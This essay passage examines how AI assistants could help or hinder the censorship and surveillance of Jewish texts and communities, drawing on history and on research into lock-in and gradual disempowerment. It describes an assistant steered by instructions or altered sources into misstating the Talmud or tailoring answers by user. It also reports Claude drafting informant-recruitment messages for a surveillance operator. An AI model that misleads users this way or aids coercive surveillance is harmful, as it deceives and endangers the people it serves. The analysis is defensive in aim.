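| Calendar | Weak | Weak, since anyone can recalculate it | Moderate on people who only look up dates | Strong, since the dates are predictable |
| Quorum of ten | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Teachers and rabbis | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, if people stop asking them | Strong |

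The practices that are hardest to falsify are often also the easiest to observe. If an AI assistant gave the wrong date for the Day of Atonement, someone would soon catch the error by calculating the date by hand from Maimonides' rules. An official could also use those rules to work out which evening to watch the synagogue. The families of Belmonte kept their fast late to avoid detection, but moving a fast by a few days would not hide it from a system that monitors people all year.

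The texts have a similar weakness, because a censor could have a model read Sefaria's whole library and list every passage about Jerusalem. The library would take a person a long time to read, but it is small for a computer. Li and colleagues searched an English web collection of more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and all of Sefaria would be a tiny fraction of that.

### A Sabbath without devices

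Orthodox Jews do not use phones, computers or televisions from just before sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, or on the main festival days. Twentieth-century rabbis largely agreed that the old Sabbath laws applied to electrical devices, though they gave different reasons. They did not have AI in mind, but the Sabbath still puts an Orthodox household out of reach of any AI assistant for about 25 hours a week, or 15 per cent of its time.

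On the Sabbath, when observant Jews do not use screens, they pray from paper books, hear the Torah read from a scroll, eat with guests and study with each other. The community therefore has to keep buying printed books and training people to read from the scroll.

Putting devices away on the Sabbath protects only a minority. In the Pew Research Center's 2020 survey, 9 per cent of American Jews called themselves Orthodox. Even for those who observe it, one day away from AI would do little to undo six days of slanted answers. The practice could also expose them, because a phone company could infer that a customer keeps the Sabbath if their phone goes silent every Friday at dusk, following the seasonal change in sunset. Inquisitors had to rely on servants to report signs of observance such as clean sheets.

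### One word in 1553 and today

The Talmud says that God made the Jews swear not to go up to the land of Israel "as a wall", which is one word in Hebrew. If a ruler who wanted to stop Jews from emigrating removed that word, the oath would forbid them to go up at all.

In 1553, the ruler would first need somebody who knew the passage, probably a convert. He could then order the printers of Venice to leave the word out of their next edition. But Daniel Bomberg had printed the complete Talmud there thirty years earlier and sold it abroad, so a student in Salonica with an old copy could find the gap in minutes. The new page would also look odd, because Zeira would still be arguing that the oath was only about going up "as a wall", and Rashi's commentary in the margin would still be explaining the word. The ruler would have to change both, and then every later book that quoted them.

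Some of the censors' changes lasted, such as the substitutes for the word "gentile". This was partly because printers kept copying them and the argument still made sense with the new words.

If most people read the Talmud through an AI assistant, the ruler could leave every copy alone and have the company instruct the assistant to tell users who ask about moving to Israel that the Talmud forbids it. Or he could alter the one copy that the assistant searches. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the second method could work. When models could consult a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, their answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners.

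Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask the assistant about the oath in a year. One in a hundred opens the page it cites, and one in twenty of those reads closely enough to see that the page differs from the assistant's answer. The ruler cannot keep his change secret, because any of those 500 people could expose it. But the other 999,500 still have the wrong version, and many of them would check a rumour of the change by asking the assistant.

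Readers who relied on an AI assistant would also have no copies to compare. Comparing copies exposed both scribes' mistakes and censors' cuts. Bomberg's buyers all got the same page, but an assistant can word its answer differently for each user. It could even give the correct text to users who write like scholars and an altered one to everyone else. The best defences are keeping the book, consulting the source, and putting the same question to models from rival companies and countries.

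### Which old limits would AI remove?

Rulers once had trouble finding people who could read what they wanted to suppress, but AI will probably end that shortage. According to Ryan and colleagues, commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because the market is small, so the state is paying for models that can monitor those languages. Anthropic describes a China-based operator who knew no Arabic and tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote his messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in, though it declined some of his worst requests.

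Hebrew would be easier, because it has a large modern literature and many of its older texts are online. The Aramaic of the Talmud may be harder for a while, since Sefaria's translator found that his tools handled it poorly. But a censor only has to find a passage, which is much easier than translating it well.

A state can reach some people beyond its borders. The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria, for example, looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese police could threaten. But a state can't stop another country from printing books, running its own computers or taking in refugees. AI would remove this limit only if the main powers cooperated or one of them came to dominate the rest.

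Rulers might also need their subjects less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even harsh governments have had to keep people reasonably content, because they needed them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and police. If AI did most of this, a government would lose less by mistreating people, and its machines would not refuse orders. The bishop of Speyer gave Jews a charter because he wanted merchants, and a ruler whose income came from data centres would have less reason to do so. This assumes that AI replaces most human work and the state gets the proceeds. The change would also matter less than it might seem, because rulers' need for Jewish money never protected Jews very reliably.

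Killing and expulsion did far more damage than censorship, and both depend on finding people. German officials in the occupied Netherlands could use population registers that recorded religion. An AI system that can infer religion from what someone does on Friday evenings would make such a register unnecessary. Such a system seems more dangerous than anything AI could do to the text of the Talmud.

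### Could control last forever?

Jews survived many hostile rulers by outlasting them. The families of Belmonte waited about four centuries. This strategy works only if regimes eventually end, and some writers think AI could make a regime permanent.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if it had artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. Since written goals need interpreting, it would also store AI minds that could judge new cases as its founders would have wanted. For a hard question, it would start fresh copies of these minds, before their views could change, tell them the facts and take a majority vote. AI systems, which need not age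 or die, would do all its work. If the institution were also stronger than everyone else combined, it would have the resources to watch every possible rival.

Jewish scribes used some of the same methods, including master copies and majority votes among scrolls. But they could not preserve the interpreter, and the rabbis read "an eye for an eye" as a payment of money even though the text had not changed. A regime that could always ask its founders what they had meant would leave much less room for such reinterpretation.

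The philosopher Toby Ord calls such an outcome an unrecoverable dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020). A small group might impose it, most people might mistakenly want it, or nobody might want it but people might be unable to escape it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the third kind could arise. Companies and governments hand work to AI because their competitors do, until the economy, the culture and the state no longer depend on people, and people can no longer steer them.

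Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that permanence would be feasible, not that it is likely. They accept that a cautious institution might have to ban whole lines of thought, or even stop technological progress, to keep its values from drifting. Their institution would also need the agreement of most of the world's economic and military powers, and AI that reliably keeps the goals it was given, which nobody yet knows how to build. Voting among copies of an AI system removes random errors, but the copies may all make the same mistake, as scrolls copied from one faulty model do.

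*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual loss of control, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted throughout. The criticism is fair, because a society in that much trouble might struggle to keep its chip factories running. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

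A regime that lasts for millions of years therefore looks very unlikely, but a small people could lose its traditions in far less time. The Jews of Kaifeng lost their Hebrew in three or four generations, and Soviet Jews lost most of their religious practice in about seventy years. A government that used AI to keep control for a century could cause similar losses within its borders, and only Jews living elsewhere could then bring the learning back.

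### Help for the people under control

AI could also make suppression harder. The handwritten books burned in Paris filled carts. Sefaria's entire library would take up a few gigabytes and fit on a memory card that a traveller could hide in a shoe.

Reading it no longer requires a connection or anyone's permission either. Some models are free to download and run on one's own computer. Axios reports that the government of Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally, on models other than Claude. A banned community could also run a model locally, using it to translate and teach. That would be much safer than an online service, which can record every question a pupil asks.

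Models for small languages could be just as useful to the people who speak them. A model that can monitor Tibetan can probably also help teach it, and the stated purpose of some Chinese projects is translation or education. The effect on speakers depends on who runs the model and who sees what pupils type.

The Jews of Kaifeng hoped for help from a passing stranger who could read their scroll. A phone could now provide much of that help, including teaching their children the Hebrew alphabet, but it could not count as one of the ten men they needed for a service.
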